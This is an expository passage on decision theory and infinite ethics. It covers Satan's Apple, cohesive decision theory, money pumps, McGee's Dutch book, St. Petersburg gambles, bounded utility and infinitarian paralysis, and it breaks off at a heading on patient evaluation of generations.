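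Gretel can foresee all this, but she will still lose money. If she refuses the first bet, she will still accept the second, which by her present credences is worth 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 3, or about −$1.33. Accepting both costs her only $1, so she does better to take the first bet as well. If she could bind herself to decline the second bet, she would take only the first and expect to gain 33 cents. She would therefore pay up to $1.33 to bind herself.

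Arntzenius and colleagues put Gretel in the same class as Eve, as a rational agent who loses because she cannot bind herself. But Eve's beliefs and preferences stay the same throughout, and her loss comes from the infinite series of offers. Gretel faces only two offers and loses because her credence in R will predictably rise. An agent whose credences are conglomerable in this partition would avoid Gretel's loss even if it could not bind itself.

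### Does the inability to bind excuse a theory?

Meacham rejects the principle behind this excuse, which is that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. An agent that can bind itself has extra options, so it faces a different decision problem, and good advice in that problem does not make up for bad advice in the original one. Meacham remarks that omniscience would also be useful, but that we can't ignore a theory's bad results for agents that lack it.

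Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a theory is not at fault if no other theory could do better. He then describes one that does better, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It evaluates whole policies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face. The agent ranks these policies using its initial credences and then performs the act that the best policy prescribes, even if it cannot bind itself to that policy. If no policy is best, the agent may follow one that comes close enough, so Eve may take 100 pieces and stop. Judged in advance, even by causal decision theory's own standard, stopping after 100 pieces is worth almost 1, while acting as a causal decision theorist is worth −9.

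A defender of the standard theory can ask why Eve should stop at 100 pieces, since piece 101 would leave her better off even by the preferences she had when she started. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that agents only face individual decisions at particular times, so a norm that applies only to whole sequences would not motivate them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that the stopping point was arbitrary, so the agent has no reason to stop when she reaches it.

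Even under cohesive decision theory, Eve could take every piece without ever doing something the theory forbids, because for every k, taking piece k belongs to some near-best policy, such as one that stops soon afterwards. Meacham claims only that the theory permits her to stop. Requiring her to stop would need a theory on which having made a plan is itself a reason to carry it out, and he mentions proposals by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. Evaluating acts by policies has other drawbacks too. Meacham's theory implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar because the policy of going and not drinking is best, even if he expects to drink once he is there.

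Satan's Apple also threatens money-pump arguments. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade in a circle, and many philosophers infer that such preferences are irrational. Eve's preferences are not circular, but "take nothing", "take the first piece", "take the first two" and so on are each better than the one before, and they approach "take everything", which is worse than where she started. A trader could exploit her too, by charging half the value of each piece. If binding does not account for her loss and her preferences are still blameless, a sure loss does not prove that an agent's preferences are irrational.

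Gustafsson replies that foresight protects an agent with sensible preferences. He considers a series of trades that each bring the agent more money, with a penalty for accepting them all. Rationality cannot require accepting every trade, he argues, because the agent would then foresee at the first trade that accepting leads to the penalty, and would do better to refuse. The argument is valid, but in Gustafsson's series a refusal ends the offers, whereas Satan still offers Eve piece 2 after she refuses piece 1. If she foresees that she will take all the later pieces, refusing the first does not help her.

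Even where a refusal does end the offers, the agent's beliefs about itself can be unstable. Suppose that Eve has credence 0.01 that she will take every piece, and credence 0.99/2ⁿ⁺¹ that she will stop after exactly n pieces. Once she has taken 10, her credence that she will take them all is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/2¹⁰) ≈ 0.91,

so she should stop. Under countable additivity, any positive initial credence that she will take them all eventually has this effect. But if she concludes that she is certain to stop at some point, the next piece looks safe again. With a merely finitely additive prior, she can hold on to that conclusion forever. If she considers every stopping point equally likely, then after any number of pieces she is still certain that she will stop, and also certain that she won't stop within the next million pieces.

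In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales defends causal decision theory against arguments based on the harm it does to those who follow it. One possible defence is that every sequence of choices open to Eve is worse than some other, so ending up with a worse one doesn't by itself show that she chose irrationally. This is true, but how much worse it is also matters. If Eve stops after 10 pieces, she misses out on less than a thousandth of a unit, but if she takes every piece, she ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all.

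### When a best plan exists

Many formal models of ideal agents exclude these cases by discounting. Suppose an agent chooses among finitely many actions at each step, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and gives each step's reward γ times the weight of the previous step's, where γ is below 1. A plan with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … has the value

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If two plans agree for the first n steps, their values differ by at most γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + … = γⁿ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and n = 100, that is less than 0.0003. This property is called continuity at infinity, and it guarantees a best plan:

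1. Let V be the smallest number that no plan's value exceeds, and take a sequence of plans whose values approach V.
2. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these plans share one. Keep only those plans. Infinitely many of them share a second action, and so on.
3. The shared actions form a plan. For every n, it agrees for n steps with plans whose values are as close to V as we like, so its own value is at least V − γⁿ/(1 − γ). Since this holds for every n, its value is V.

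Under uncertainty, a plan specifies an action for each possible history of observations and rewards. If there are finitely many histories of each length, the same proof works. The proof does not need countable additivity, because the expected value of the first n rewards is a finite sum and the later rewards add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ).

Continuity also rules out Eve's predicament, in which changing finitely many choices would not improve her plan of taking everything. If another plan were better, a discounting agent could gain by following it for long enough and then returning to its original plan. So a plan that no finite set of changes improves must be a best plan.

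Discounting future days gives Trumped a best plan. Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0, and that God stops making offers once Donald refuses. If Donald accepts n deals, he spends n days in Hell and then 2n in Heaven. Without discounting, the total is n, so there is no best plan, and as n grows the plans approach an eternity in Hell. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best plan is to accept exactly 20 deals, which is worth about 8.9, compared with −100 for an eternity in Hell.

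Without discounting, an agent who reasons one step at a time may fail to follow a best plan even when one exists. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Saying "1" every time is a best plan, but no single answer affects whether he wins, so he has no reason to prefer "1" on any occasion and may say "0" forever.

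Discounting provides this safety by limiting which preferences the agent can have. Eve's expulsion depends on the whole infinite collection of her choices, so no discounted sum of rewards for the separate steps can represent it. The safety also requires that the agent have finitely many actions. If it can name any positive integer n and receive 1 − 1/n, it has no best choice even in a single step.

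### Choosing a whole policy at the start

An agent without these protections can still rank whole policies by its prior and follow the one it picks. This prevents sure losses, even under a merely finitely additive prior. If a policy loses at least a fixed amount in every outcome, its expected value is negative, so the agent prefers to do nothing. Gretel would accept her first bet and decline the second. In Dubins's example, where a number on a screen makes the agent certain that a hidden coin landed heads, the agent would no longer pay to avoid looking, because a policy can ignore the number.

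A best policy may still not exist. In Dubins's example, the policy of betting on heads only if the number is at most k keeps improving as k grows, as de Finetti's rules do. Discounting would not help, since the agent has only two actions and makes a single decision. The problem arises because the screen can show infinitely many numbers and the prior is not countably additive.

The agent must also be able to follow its policy against its later judgment, as Gretel must when she declines the second bet. If she conditionalizes, her credences still change in a direction she could predict, and she avoids the loss only by not acting on her new credences.

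## Unbounded utilities: favourable bets that add up to a sure loss

An agent with discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and 1 can get a total discounted reward of at most 1/(1 − γ) from any plan. Many people would put no upper limit on the value of saving lives, for example. But an agent with unbounded utilities can accept a series of favourable bets that together guarantee a loss, even if its prior is countably additive.

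### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee published such a series in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues tell, Bill Gates values every extra dollar as much as the last. In St. Petersburg he meets a man who is about to toss a fair coin until it lands tails. The man offers him infinitely many bets, starting with these four:

| Bet | Bill loses | Bill gains | Expected value |
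|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if the first tails is on toss 3 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

A bet is void if neither of its conditions holds. From the second bet on, Bill is twice as likely to lose as to win, but he would win more than twice as much as he would lose, and bet n has an expected value of 1/2ⁿ dollars. If he takes all the bets and the first tails comes on toss n, he loses one dollar more on bet n + 1 than he wins on bet n. If tails never comes, he loses a dollar on bet 1. Bill is therefore certain to lose a dollar to the man, however the coin lands.

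Gabriel lost his bets on the planets because his prior gave each planet probability 0. Bill's probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, so his loss must come from the growing stakes. If he takes only the first ten bets, he wins $3,069 with probability 1/1,024, breaks even with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise loses $1. Together these bets are worth almost $2, and only the large prize contributes positive value. Each further bet roughly doubles the prize and moves it one toss later, so if he takes every bet, there is no toss on which he could win it.

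Stern and Kadane's proof that a countably additive agent is safe from infinite sets of bets does not cover this case, because it requires the total size of the expected gains and losses to be finite. Here nearly every bet has an expected gain and an expected loss of about $3 each. Without that condition, the value of a package of bets can depend on the order in which its parts are added. The odd-numbered bets are worth about $1.67 if Bill adds up their expected values bet by bet, but if he adds up the possible results toss by toss, the running total keeps swinging between about $1.67 and −$1.33.

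In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares Bill's problem to naming any positive integer and receiving that many dollars. As with Eve's apple, there is no best choice, so Bill need not take every bet. Arntzenius and colleagues agree and doubt that unbounded utility is to blame. Suppose infinitely many friends stand in a line, numbered from 0, and each friend n hands $n to the friend before. Everyone ends up a dollar richer. Similarly, the man in St. Petersburg could split his bets into pieces with a maximum loss of $1 and offer each piece to a different person. Each person would have a favourable bet, even with a bounded utility, and the man would still be sure of his dollar.

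This is a good defence of an agent that chooses a whole package of bets at once, since the agent can stop after ten. The defence does not help when the agent makes only two choices.

### Two tickets

In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, based on one by the philosopher John Broome, there are two lottery tickets, A and B, and one always pays twice as much as the other. For each n = 0, 1, 2, …, the probability that A pays 2ⁿ dollars and B pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ is 1/8 × (3/4)ⁿ, and the probability of the reverse is the same. The two tickets therefore have the same chance of paying each prize.

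Suppose Bill learns that A pays $4. Then B pays $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, so its expected value is 32/7, or about $4.57. B's expected value is 8/7 of what A pays whenever A pays more than $1, and if A pays $1, B is sure to pay $2. So Bill will prefer B by at least 28 cents whatever he learns about A, and by the same calculation he will prefer A by at least 28 cents whatever he learns about B.

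Conglomerability fails here for expected utility. Bill's credences are still conglomerable, because they are countably additive and every cell has positive probability. But the difference B − A has a positive expectation in every cell of one partition and a negative expectation in every cell of another, so no overall expectation could lie within the range of conditional expectations for both partitions.

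The case in which A pays 2ⁿ and B pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ contributes 1/8 × (3/2)ⁿ to the expected difference, and the reverse case contributes the same amount with a minus sign. If Bill pairs each case with its reverse, the total is 0. If he groups the cases by the value of A, every group is positive and the total is infinite. If he groups them by the value of B, the total is minus infinity. A maximum prize would remove the conflict. If no ticket could pay more than $1,024, B would pay only $512 whenever A paid $1,024, and the expected loss in that case would exactly cancel the expected gains in all the others.

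Bill can lose money in two steps. First he learns the value of A and can pay 1 cent to have B − A added to his bank account. He then forgets A's value, learns the value of B, and can pay 1 cent to have A − B added. Each offer has a positive expected value when he receives it, but if he accepts both, he loses 2 cents. The same loss can occur without forgetting if two friends share their winnings and one learns A while the other learns B. Even if they talk and agree that it is pointless for both to pay, each will still expect to gain by paying. Arntzenius and colleagues again attribute the loss to people's inability to bind themselves or each other.

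### A ticket with no fair price

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) examine the game using the example of Lin, who values money linearly. Lin ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected value. She also prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

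A version of the game that pays nothing after the nth toss is worth n dollars to Lin. The full game is better than each of these versions, so she values a ticket for it above every finite sum. But the ticket is sure to pay only a finite sum, so she would prefer any prize that was better than every finite sum. No prize is therefore exactly as good as the ticket. Giving the ticket an infinite utility, whether as a hyperreal or some other exotic number, does not help, because an outcome with that utility would have to be either better or worse than the ticket.

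Lin owns such a ticket, A. Someone in Long Beach offers to exchange it for ticket B, which depends on a different coin, and to add $100. The two tickets are equally good and the round trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. Before the exchange, she learns that B has paid $16. She values A above any finite sum, including $116, so she declines and goes home with A. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so following her preferences at each step was certain to leave her $50 worse off than staying at home.

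Lin still loses money if she knows about the offer in advance. Suppose she knows that the stranger will visit her, tell her what A has paid, and offer to exchange it for B at a price of $100. She also knows that she will accept, whatever A has paid, and she now considers that a bad trade. So she pays $50 to prevent the visit, although she could have let the stranger come, refused the trade and kept her money.

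### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Savage's Sure Thing Principle concerns preferences over finite partitions. Russell and Isaacs extend it to every partition whose cells all have positive probability, which makes the partition finite or countable. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle has two parts:

- If an agent considers option B at least as good as option A conditional on every cell, it must consider B at least as good as A overall.
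- If it also strictly prefers B in some cell, it must strictly prefer B overall.

Lin prefers ticket B given any result of A, and ticket A given any result of B. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

A second principle, Countable Independence, applies to gambles described only by the probabilities of their outcomes. A mixture of gambles is a gamble whose prizes are gambles. Under this principle, if each component of a countable mixture is replaced with something at least as good, the new mixture is at least as good, and it is strictly better if any component with positive probability gets strictly better. The version for finite mixtures is the Independence axiom in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

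The St. Petersburg ticket shows in a single step that Lin's preferences violate Countable Independence. The ticket is a mixture of prizes, paying $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, and so on. If we replace each prize with a new St. Petersburg ticket, which Lin prefers to every prize, the result is a St. Petersburg ticket for certain. Countable Independence would then require Lin to prefer the ticket to itself.

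Russell and Isaacs argue against accepting the finite principles while rejecting the countable ones, because the best arguments for the finite principles do not depend on the number of cells. An agent that violates the finite Sure Thing Principle can end up with a plan that is sure to be worse than another, and may pay to avoid information. Lin also ends up with such a plan and pays to avoid information. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary, since nobody has a finite list of everything that might be outside the window.

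They also consider the two excuses that Arntzenius and colleagues offered for Eve. The first is that she has no best plan. This excuses someone who faces McGee's infinite list of bets, but not Lin, who has only three plans and picks one that is worse than staying at home. The second is that she cannot bind herself. This could excuse Lin, but it would equally excuse agents who violate the finite Sure Thing Principle, so anyone who accepts it loses a major argument for expected utility theory.

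### Conflicts that need no utility function

The difficulty does not depend on representing preferences by numbers. Let N be the status quo, and suppose an agent's preferences satisfy three premises:

1. **Unbounded stakes.** There is an endless sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that the agent prefers a half chance of X₁ (and otherwise N) to N for certain, a half chance of X₂ to X₁ for certain, a half chance of X₃ to X₂ for certain, and so on.
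2. **Dominance.** If every component of a countable mixture is replaced by something the agent prefers, it prefers the new mixture.
3. **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers each of two gambles to the other, so it never prefers a gamble to itself.

Let G be the gamble that gives N with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. We can improve every component of G by replacing N with a half chance of X₁, X₁ with a half chance of X₂, X₂ with a half chance of X₃, and so on. The new gamble gives X₁ with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, and N with the remaining probability of 1/2. By the second premise, the agent prefers this new gamble to G, but the two are identical, so the agent prefers G to itself, which contradicts the third premise. The proof doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles,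 or even that its preferences are transitive.

Weakening the second premise, the natural one to question, does not remove the conflict. Suppose that improving every component need only make the mixture at least as good. A half chance of a St. Petersburg ticket is still better than any prize the ticket can pay. Replacing every prize with this half chance therefore improves every component, so the half chance is at least as good as the ticket itself. The same holds for a one-in-a-million chance. An agent that accepts this must deny that a chance of something good is worse than having it for certain.

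If there is also no limit to how bad outcomes can be, an even weaker premise leads to a contradiction. The premise is that a mixture of gambles that are each worse than the status quo is itself worse than the status quo, and likewise for "better". For example, a gamble might win 1 unit of utility with probability 1/2, lose 3 with probability 1/4, win 9 with probability 1/8, lose 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair each win with the next loss, the pairs contribute 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, then 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and so on. These are all negative, so the gamble is worse than the status quo. If we instead set the first win aside and pair each loss with the next win, the first win contributes 1/2 and the pairs contribute −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, then 27/32, and so on. These are all positive, so the gamble is also better than the status quo.

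With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each pair contributes exactly 0. The gamble is then exactly as good as the status quo under the first grouping, but better under the second because of the first win. To avoid this conflict, the agent must deny that a mixture of gambles, each exactly as good as the status quo, is itself exactly as good as the status quo.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) discuss unbounded value using the story of a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

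Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of the value of gambles must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. A timid theory sometimes permits an agent to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Expected value theory is reckless exactly when value is unbounded. They also show that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles.

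Their argument uses transitivity to get from the devil's small trades to recklessness, but the proof with the gamble G doesn't need that step. The proof still works if every half chance becomes a 99.9% chance, so that G gives N with probability 0.001 and Xₖ with probability 0.001 × 0.999ᵏ. An agent that always accepts another 0.1% risk for a sufficiently better outcome therefore violates dominance whether or not its preferences are transitive.

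### Equal chances and unequal value

These arguments describe gambles only by the probabilities of their outcomes. Russell and Isaacs mention a 2009 theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that makes this practice suspect when utilities are unbounded. The theorem concerns equivalent variables, which are uncertain quantities with the same probability distribution.

Three tickets show the conflict. Let Z be the payout of a St. Petersburg ticket. Ticket X pays 2Z if one more fair coin lands heads and $2 if it lands tails. Ticket Y pays $2 on heads and 2Z on tails. Each pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, and so on, just as Z does. But X + Y = 2Z + 2 however the coins land.

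Suppose an agent is indifferent between equivalent variables and, whenever it is indifferent between two quantities, considers their difference as good as nothing. Then X − Z and Z − Y are each as good as nothing, so the agent is indifferent between them. Their difference, X + Y − 2Z, must also be as good as nothing, but it pays $2 for certain. An agent with unbounded utilities must therefore either treat gambles with identical chances differently or give up the rule about differences. Russell and Isaacs avoid this choice because Countable Independence already excludes unbounded real-valued utilities.

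### Ethical theories that add up welfare

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. If each additional good life adds the same amount, this sum has no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism use expected value and are therefore reckless about creating good lives.

Lin's second problem has a moral counterpart. Suppose a planner ranks futures by their number of happy lives, and the planner's credences about that number follow the St. Petersburg pattern. An oracle will reveal the number unless the planner gives up resources that would support 50 happy lives. If it reveals the number, it will then offer to replace the future with an independent draw from the same distribution, minus 100 lives. Any number it reveals is finite, so the planner will accept. The planner foresees that listening means exchanging the present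 gamble for an equally good one minus 100 lives, and so sacrifices 50 lives to keep the oracle silent. Listening and then refusing the trade would have sacrificed no lives.

Nobody can redraw the future or trade away lives already lived. But a planner with even a one-in-a-billion credence in a St. Petersburg distribution of future lives, and no offsetting chance of disaster, has an infinite expected total. If this holds whatever the planner does, then preventing a famine and doing nothing both have infinite expected totals, and the planner cannot use those totals to choose between them.

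The problem also affects arguments for adding up welfare. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual and social preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social preferences follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Independence is one of those axioms. If the best arguments for it also support Countable Independence, someone who relies on Harsanyi's theorem has a reason to reject sums without an upper limit. Someone who limits Independence to finite mixtures can keep the theorem, but must explain why those arguments don't also support the countable version.

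### Bounded utility

A bound on utility prevents McGee's sure loss. Suppose Bill's utility equals his gain in dollars up to $1,000 and does not rise further. The first eight bets together are worth almost 2 to him, but adding the ninth reduces their total value to about 0.96 and adding the tenth makes it slightly negative, so he stops after eight. In general, with a countably additive prior and a bounded, continuous utility, the expected utility of the first N bets approaches that of the whole series as N grows. A series that ends in a sure loss must therefore become unattractive after finitely many bets.

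Yudkowsky objects that a bound does not solve every problem with infinite series. Someone whose utility cannot exceed $1 can still keep exchanging 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then for 87.5 cents the next day, and so on, and never receive anything. This is true, but it is a different problem, because the payoff itself drops at the limit, as in Satan's Apple, where Eve's utilities were also bounded. A bound prevents only jumps in expected value that come from ever larger stakes.

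McGee considered the bound "altogether unreasonable". Russell and Isaacs quote his objection that there would have to be some future date after which a thousand years of utter happiness would be worth less than a Snickers bar today. They note that this assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever happens later. Arntzenius and colleagues give an example that does not need this assumption. For any probability above 0, however small, there is some number of extra years of life that their Methuselah would rather have with that probability than a dollar for sure. His preferences seem coherent, but only an unbounded utility can represent them.

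Bounded utilities also make an agent timid. Suppose x more years of life have utility 1 − 1/2^(x/100). A certain thousand years then has a utility of about 0.99902, so the agent prefers it to a 99.9% chance of any finite number of years. Beckstead and Thomas add that, in ethics, a timid theory can make the best action depend on what happened in remote regions that nobody can affect. If value levels off as total welfare grows, the case for a risky rescue may depend on how many happy people lived in a distant galaxy.

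An ordinary bound is stricter than Countable Independence requires. Russell and Isaacs show that, given finite Independence, it is enough to rule out endless sequences of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. This condition, which they call Limitedness, permits infinite differences in value. For example, an agent might prefer any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park, and use the chance of the park only to break ties. Such preferences can be represented by a list of bounded utilities, which the agent compares in order of importance. The list can go on forever towards less important goods, but there can't be an endless ascent in which each good is infinitely better than the one before. Such a list can't represent Methuselah's preferences, since no finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a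 dollar.

Russell and Isaacs say they do not know which side to take. Methuselah's preferences seem reasonable to them, and they find similar preferences about saving large numbers of people even more compelling. But someone with such preferences would trade any finite lifespan for a St. Petersburg ticket that is sure to grant only a finite lifespan.

### Restricting the gambles or the prior

An agent can keep unbounded utilities if it never has to evaluate gambles like the St. Petersburg ticket. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires only that finite mixtures of gambles count as gambles, whereas the proofs above all use infinite mixtures. Arntzenius and colleagues call banning such gambles a "craven line of retreat" and would do it only as a last resort. A ban on offering these gambles would not prevent Bill's loss in the two-ticket game, because each offer he receives has only two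 possible outcomes. The ban would also have to restrict his credences about the tickets before he learns anything.

The restriction can take the form of a prior that penalizes hypotheses about huge stakes, so that probabilities fall faster than utilities rise. The two tickets show exactly how fast is enough. Replace 3/4 in the example with a number r between 0 and 1, so that each case has probability (1 − r)/2 × rⁿ. If A pays more than $1, the expected value of B is

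A × (2r + 1/2)/(1 + r),

which exceeds A exactly when r is above 1/2. The expected value of each ticket is finite exactly when r is below 1/2. With r = 0.4, B is worth about 7% less than A whenever A pays more than $1. It is worth a dollar more if A pays $1, and the two effects cancel overall.

This solution still works after the agent learns something new. If the absolute value of the agent's utility has a finite expectation, then learning an event of probability p can multiply that expectation by at most 1/p, so it stays finite. The agent can keep its unbounded utilities and still compare its options by expected utility, as long as the penalty covers everything it might do.

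The drawback is that the agent's credences must depend on its values. Two agents with the same evidence may need different priors because only one cares without limit about the number of future lives. In McGee's case, Bill cannot reasonably doubt that the coin is fair, so the penalty has to reduce his credence that a stranger could pay $3,069, then $3 million, and so on. That doubt seems sensible for one stranger's promises, but it is harder to justify for hypotheses about the size of the universe, which may be simple to state however many lives they imply. A universal prior over computable hypotheses, which favours simple ones, does not supply the penalty.

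### Ranking by stochastic dominance

Finally, an agent could compare gambles without computing expectations. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. A St. Petersburg ticket plus $1 dominates the ticket alone, although both have infinite expected value. Tickets A and B have the same probability of each payoff, so an agent that follows this rule will not pay a cent to exchange one unseen ticket for the other.

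On its own, the rule leaves too many options unranked. For example, it does not rank a gamble with a 99% chance of winning a million dollars and a 1% chance of losing one dollar above or below getting nothing. Great uncertainty about the rest of the world can help, because adding the same independent uncertainty to two options can make one dominate the other. But whether it does depends on how that uncertainty is distributed. One could instead rank gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected value and use dominance for the rest. Lin does this, which is how she lost $50 on a trip to Long Beach.

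## An infinite population in which everyone counts equally

In the St. Petersburg game, every possible prize is finite and only the expected prize is infinite. If the universe contains infinitely many people, total welfare can be infinite even when nothing is uncertain. One might compare such worlds by replacing the total with an average that weights everyone equally. That average is the expected welfare of a person chosen by a fair lottery over the population, so it has the same problems as the lottery.

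### Infinitarian paralysis

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed ε > 0, it contains infinitely many lives, experiences or other bearers of value worth at least ε each, and infinitely many worth −ε or less. The good and the bad in such a world both add up to infinity. A person can do only a finite amount of good or harm, and adding a finite amount to an infinite one does not change it. A utilitarian who compares totals must therefore be indifferent between causing a famine and ending world hunger. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

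The problem arises even if we aren't certain that the world is infinite. Cosmological evidence suggests that it probably is, and any positive credence in a canonically infinite world makes the expected amounts of good and bad infinite whatever one does. Using average welfare instead doesn't help, because one person's actions cannot change the average welfare of infinitely many people. Bostrom also explains why this problem is harder to escape than Pascal's wager. Someone can answer Pascal by denying that they want Heaven infinitely much, but anyone who holds that a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts has to accept that infinitely many good lives have infinite value.

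### A randomly chosen inhabitant

The LessWrong post *A system of infinite ethics* proposes to value a universe by how satisfied an agent should expect to be if it knew only that it would be born there. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, so no universe has infinite value. If the population is finite and each position in it is equally likely, this value is the population's average satisfaction. The commenter gjm objected that for an infinite population the method requires picking a random integer, and that nobody can do this uniformly.

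The objection is right about countably additive priors, but merely finitely additive uniform priors do exist. Suppose that the proposal uses one. Number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the odd-numbered people have welfare 1 and the even-numbered people welfare 0. Everyone lives in a household of two and works in a team of three:

- Households: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}, …
- Teams: {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12}, {7, 14, 16}, …

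Half of every household is happy, but only a third of every team is. Suppose a planner could instead give everyone a welfare of 0.4. This would lower the average in every household from 0.5 to 0.4 and raise it in every team from about 0.33 to 0.4.

Under a uniform prior that follows the numbering above, a random inhabitant has expected welfare 1/2, so the planner should leave things as they are. If someone had numbered the same people team by team, a prior of the same kind would give 1/3, so the planner should make the change. Nothing about the people or their lives favours one numbering over the other.

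This is the regrouping of the integer lottery, with "happy" in place of "odd". The random inhabitant's expected welfare is 1/2, but given the inhabitant's team it is 1/3, whichever team that is. In the discussion of the post, gjm comes closest to making this link. He or she traces the problem to a random integer and to the possibility of rearranging people, but does not mention conditional probabilities or conglomerability.

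In gjm's main example, a biased coin flip decides whether each person is happy, with a 99.9% chance of happiness in one universe and 0.1% in the other. With probability 1, both universes contain infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy people, so rearranging the people can turn one universe into the other. In another example, a machine creates 1 happy person, 1 unhappy person, 2 happy people, 6 unhappy, 24 happy, 120 unhappy, and so on through the factorials. The happy share is about 18% after the group of 120, 85% after the next group and 13% after the one after that. As the groups grow, this share swings closer to 0 and 1. Even if the prior has to follow the order of creation, the probability that a random inhabitant is happy can be anything from 0 to 1.

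A uniform prior doesn't resolve the paralysis either. It gives each person probability 0, so torturing 1,000 people leaves the expected welfare of a random inhabitant unchanged. Even if everyone benefits, with person n gaining 1/n, the expected gain is 0, as in the discussion of Hill's rule.

The post answers the charge of paralysis by rejecting causal decision theory. If an agent's choice determines what all sufficiently similar agents in similar circumstances do, it affects infinitely many people, who may make up a positive share of the population. This helps only if that share has a definite size. In reply to gjm, the author therefore suggested a probability distribution over descriptions of an agent's circumstances, perhaps one that gives simpler descriptions more weight.

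Such a distribution can be countably additive, which would remove the conflict between households and teams. But a description may fit infinitely many people, some happy and some not, and finding the chance of happiness given that description then requires another lottery over all of them. If instead each description fits one person, nearly all the weight must fall on a finite number of people, so people do not count equally. As gjm also pointed out, the weights depend on how descriptions map to situations, and no mapping seems privileged.

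### Ordering people by where they live

Position in space and time provides an order that does not depend on how anyone numbers the population. Bostrom describes a proposal by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan for cases in which the bearers of value have an "essential natural order", as days do and people arguably do not. Consider two possible lives of an immortal person, with these daily levels of welfare:

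- Life A: 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …
- Life B: 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

Both totals are infinite, but from day 4 onwards life A's running total is ahead, and its lead grows by one unit every two days. Adding the days in a different order could reverse the result. If we count three odd-numbered days for every even-numbered day, each group of four adds 11 to life A's total and 12 to life B's. Nobody lives through the days in that order, so it is reasonable to prefer chronological order.

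For a population spread through space, the corresponding method compares the welfare inside an expanding region. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* argues that position in space and time provides the only natural and essential order that solves the problem. It admits that this makes location morally relevant, which departs from traditional consequentialism.

The departure is serious, because the method can rank a world as worse even though everyone in it is better off. Suppose the people in the earlier example live one per kilometre along an endless road, household by household, so that half the people on any long stretch are happy. In a second world, the same people live team by team, and each has 0.1 more welfare. Average welfare along the road is 0.5 in the first world and about 0.43 in the second, so the method ranks the second as worse.

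In a finite world, raising every person's welfare is an improvement, and so is raising welfare at every position in space and time. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, explain that no theory can keep both principles in an infinite world, a result they trace to a 1995 paper by the philosopher James Cain. In an example like Cain's, infinitely many immortal people start out happy. Person 1 becomes miserable forever on day 1, person 2 on day 2, and so on. On any given day only finitely many people are miserable, but every person has only finitely many happy days, followed by endless misery.

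This is another form of Lévy's example of two fair lotteries. One lottery picks a person and the other picks a day, and the person is happy on that day exactly when their number is higher than the day's. The probability that the person is happy is 1 given any day, but 0 given any person. Ordering by time makes this world look wonderful, yet every inhabitant would have good reason to dread living there, so the example counts against letting times take priority over people.

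### Patient evaluation of generations

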